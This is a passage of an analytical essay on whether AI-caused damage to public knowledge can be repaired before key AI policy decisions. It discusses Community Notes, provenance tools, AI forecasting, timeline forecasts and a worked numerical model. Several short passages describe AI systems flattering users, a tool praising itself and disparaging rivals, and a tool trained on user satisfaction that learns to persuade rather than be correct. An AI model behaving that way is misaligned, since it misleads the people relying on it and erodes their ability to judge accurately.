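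None of these obstacles depends on voters being misinformed. For most of 2025 and 2026, federal AI policy was looser than the public said it wanted. A better-informed public might not have changed that, since the president opposed strict rules and most voters cared more about other issues. This gap between policy and public opinion fits the view that a few people make the decisions, at least until voters can replace some of them in an election.

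But better information could have helped in ways that polls do not reveal. Voters who understood the risks of advanced AI might have ranked AI higher among their concerns, or asked candidates about model testing as well as data centres. They might also have decided the danger was smaller than they had thought. No one has measured what the country would have chosen if its public and leaders had been better informed. Researchers could study part of this by giving a random sample of voters several days with balanced evidence and independent experts, then comparing the policies they favour with those favoured by similar voters who had neither. If the two groups wanted much the same laws, poor public knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the country's current policies.

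## Can the damage be repaired before the decisions are taken?

Even serious damage to public knowledge will not affect later decisions if society repairs it first. Whether it does depends on how quickly people and institutions correct the damage, whether the damage makes itself worse, and how soon the decisions come.

### Does bad information lead to worse information?

Forethought argues that both good and bad epistemics reinforce themselves. People with accurate information and good tools for reasoning are better at judging which new sources and tools to trust, so they improve further, while people who are already misled tend to trust the wrong ones. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of improvement, and cults and Scientology as examples of decline. Cults often make members cut contact with friends who question the group, and Scientology treats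 psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

AI may strengthen this effect because inaccurate output can become training data, and because early AI systems shape what users expect and therefore what companies can sell. Someone used to a flattering chatbot may find an honest one unpleasant and stop using it.

Forethought accepts that other forces work against deception. Deceiving a whole population takes a lot of work, and the more a government distorts the truth, the more opposition it provokes and the fewer people will help it. People also learn to recognise new kinds of deception. Beliefs can stray only so far from reality while people can still see some of it for themselves or get information from other countries.

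But Forethought expects AI to weaken these forces. A government that automates its propaganda needs fewer willing helpers. People may not have time to adapt to one change before the next arrives. They may also lose touch with outside sources if they get most of their information through AI systems. Forethought therefore thinks it fairly likely that epistemics will become much better or much worse than ever before, but does not predict which.

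The historical examples give only limited support for the idea that a society with poor ways of forming beliefs can't improve them. The Scientific Revolution began in societies that still executed people for witchcraft. Cults show what can happen when people lose access to outside sources, but they control small groups by isolating them from a society that mostly disagrees. AI would have to isolate a whole country to have the same effect on its politics.

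### How long damage has lasted

Changes of opinion fade quickly in experiments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert debaters, the AI's effect halved every two to four months, assuming it faded at a steady rate. At that rate, a single wave of AI persuasion in 2026 would have almost no effect on a decision in 2028.

Lost trust can last far longer. Americans trust the federal government even less now than they did just after Vietnam and Watergate. Their trust in scientists is still below its April 2020 level, although that may have been an unusual peak. But trust in national governments across OECD countries soon recovered from its recent dip.

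Some recoveries in trust repair little. When the presidency last changed hands, distrust of the federal government mostly shifted from Republicans to Democrats.

These cases show that distrust can last for decades, but they do not show that it sustains itself. Americans may have gone on distrusting their government because it kept giving them reasons to. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which an institution clearly improved and people still did not trust it.

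Institutions can adapt faster than public trust recovers, though their changes sometimes have drawbacks. Daniel Stenberg stopped paying for reports of flaws in curl within about a year of AI-written reports becoming a serious problem. This discouraged worthless reports but also removed a reward for finding real flaws.

### The hope that later AI will undo the harm

Some researchers hope that better AI will repair the damage that today's AI does. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it, he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of a takeover. That estimate is a personal judgement, but it explains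 why he values AI that could give companies and governments good advice.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that such tools could arrive quickly. The main obstacle used to be weak AI models, but now it is that too few people are seriously trying to build the tools. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power could build powerful tools in a short time.

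It would then be harder to get people to use the right tools, and even an accurate tool cannot help if nobody trusts it. Forethought also worries about "trust lock-in", because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. A mediocre early system could keep its users after better ones appeared, particularly if it praised itself and criticised its rivals. Forethought recommends letting outsiders inspect how each tool works and measure how well it performs. It does not recommend holding back early tools, since another tool would then get the advantage of being first.

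Even a trusted tool could be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but they have no such test for advice about whether an AI system deserves rights. If developers train a tool to give answers that people find satisfying, it may learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

Finnveden thinks people are more willing to support an impartial method before they know what it will conclude. Suppose an AI adviser's first important finding is that a company should halt a training run. The company would have a strong reason to attack the adviser, and its political allies might join in. It would be harder for them to attack the adviser if they had already agreed to rely on it.

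The fastest way to build these tools is to use AI that can do research by itself, but whether to build such AI is one of the decisions the tools are supposed to improve. Tools built this way would arrive too late for that decision, though they could help with later ones. The companies with the most computing power to build the tools also have a large financial interest in the results.

### Notes that opposing sides must accept

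The best evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes and rate one another's. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, people shared the post 46 per cent less over the next two days. But over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because roughly three-quarters of the sharing had already happened. If the notes had appeared when half the sharing was still to come, the same effect would have produced a 23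 per cent reduction. Only 17 per cent of the posts for which someone proposed a note ever got one.

AI can help with both speed and coverage. In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent over the following year. They work on Community Notes and built its largest AI writer, which produced 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it did so first 60 per cent of the time.

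Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Some of these would otherwise have had no correction, but volunteers may have skipped posts that already had an AI note. The 86 per cent increase is therefore not an exact measure of how many notes AI added.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote about the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 100 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

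The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a problem that AI makes worse. Raters who criticised a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

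Community Notes may help least with a dispute over a training run. *Request a Note* (2025) found that raters were less likely to judge notes on political and scientific topics helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that contributors also tend to rate notes lower when the writer is from the other political side, and that simulations suggest this tendency can strongly affect the algorithm's results. If one party rejected a safety test, an accurate note about the test might never appear.

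Notes that both sides agree on can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues train their AI to write notes that raters will find helpful, so it could learn to repeat a mistake that both sides share. A 2024 study they cite offers some reassurance, as 97 per cent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out before AI began writing notes.

The system still depends on volunteers. In 2024, between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month, but the number mostly declined in 2025, according to the online publication Indicator. Indicator also warns that a tiny group of bot operators increasingly decides which topics and languages get notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation of the first seven months, reports that only 27 AI accounts had enrolled. If the human raters also lost interest, nobody would be left to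 check the bots' notes.

### Records of where content came from

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that would let a reader select any claim and see where it came from. The tool would follow citations back to the original data and rate the reliability of each step. An official could use it to check whether a newspaper's claim about an AI model came from an independent test or from the company's press release.

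Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but small errors could add up. An AI that judged each step correctly 95 per cent of the time would get a whole five-step chain right only about 77 per cent of the time. Forethought expects such a tool to be most useful once it covers a lot of material, so it is hard to attract the first users.

Digital signatures for recordings have the same difficulty. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 videos are fake and only genuine videos carry a signature. If a tenth of the genuine videos are signed, about 2 per cent of the unsigned videos are fake, so a missing signature is very weak evidence that a video is fake. If 99 per cent are signed, about two-thirds of the unsigned videos are fake. While few genuine videos are signed, signatures could even do harm if people treated every unsigned video as a fake.

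### AI forecasting

AI could also estimate the consequences of a decision before anyone makes it. Finnveden suggests training AI forecasters on large numbers of questions that other AI systems write and later grade. Questions about the next day's news would provide plenty of training data. Forecasts of events more than a year away would produce too few results to train on, so developers would have to rely on methods that had worked for shorter-term forecasts.

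Finnveden listed a forecasting series for AI systems, run by the prediction platform Metaculus, among the early efforts in 2024. By summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems had statistically tied with ten professional forecasters, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). AI forecasts are therefore already good enough to help officials who can't afford a team of professionals.

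AI forecasters will be harder to trust on the largest decisions. If a government halted a training run because an AI forecast a disaster, nobody could find out whether the forecast was right. Officials would have to judge the system by its record on other subjects, such as elections and prices. A good record there is some evidence of skill, but it does not show that the system understands a kind of event that has never happened. An AI company's own forecaster might also be accurate on most subjects but biased about the company.

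### How soon the decisions may come

Forecasts of AI progress changed several times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts barely changed in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That month Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human researchers before 2029.

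In November the whole group moved its forecast to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027, or somewhat later when they also fitted it to an estimate for May 2026.

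The change rested mainly on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

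METR's public report omits the evidence for one important conclusion, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, so outsiders cannot fully check the forecast that makes the decisions look so urgent. But recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

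A government that wants to stop such a system from being built has to decide before it exists, perhaps within months. An agreement with China could take several years, and societies might settle questions about AI rights even later. Rapid AI progress could mean that all of these decisions have to be made sooner.

### A timing example with invented numbers

An example shows how the date of a decision changes the damage present when it is made. Suppose AI has already lowered a society's epistemic security by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and does 2 points of new damage each year. The society repairs half of any damage every five years. After *t* years, the damage is:

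*4 × 2^(−t/5) + 14.4 × (1 − 2^(−t/5))*

The first part is the original damage that has not yet been repaired. The second is the unrepaired damage added since then, which cannot exceed 14.4 points because at that level repair would remove 2 points a year, as much as is added.

The last column of the table shows what happens if good tools arrive after three years and people trust them immediately. The tools then prevent all new damage and allow the society to repair half of the remaining damage every two years.

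| Decision | Left from original damage | Left from new damage | Total without tools | Total with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| In 5 years | 2.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| In 15 years | 0.5 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 0.1 |

A short timeline, such as two years, puts the decision before AI has done most of its damage, but also before the tools can help. Waiting longer makes things much better if the tools arrive and worse if they never do. Someone who expects good tools soon therefore has a reason to delay a decision that can wait, while someone who expects none would prefer to settle it early.

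The tools help only once people trust them. If that takes another three years, the damage is still 9.2 points at a decision in year 5, but falls to 0.4 by year 15. If people instead stay loyal to a flawed early system that repairs nothing, the damage reaches 13.1 points.

The results also depend heavily on how fast the damage fades without tools. If it halves every three months, as persuasion roughly does in experiments, it stays at about 0.7 points at all three dates. If damage instead causes more damage, as Forethought fears, it will grow over time. An initial 4 points that grew by 10 per cent a year would be 4.8 points after two years, 6.4 after five and 16.7 after 15, even if AI did no new damage. At that rate, self-reinforcement would hardly affect a decision about a training run in 2028, but it could do great harm to decisions made in the 2040s. Self-reinforcement would matter sooner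 if AI made the damage grow much faster, but no one has yet measured the growth rate.
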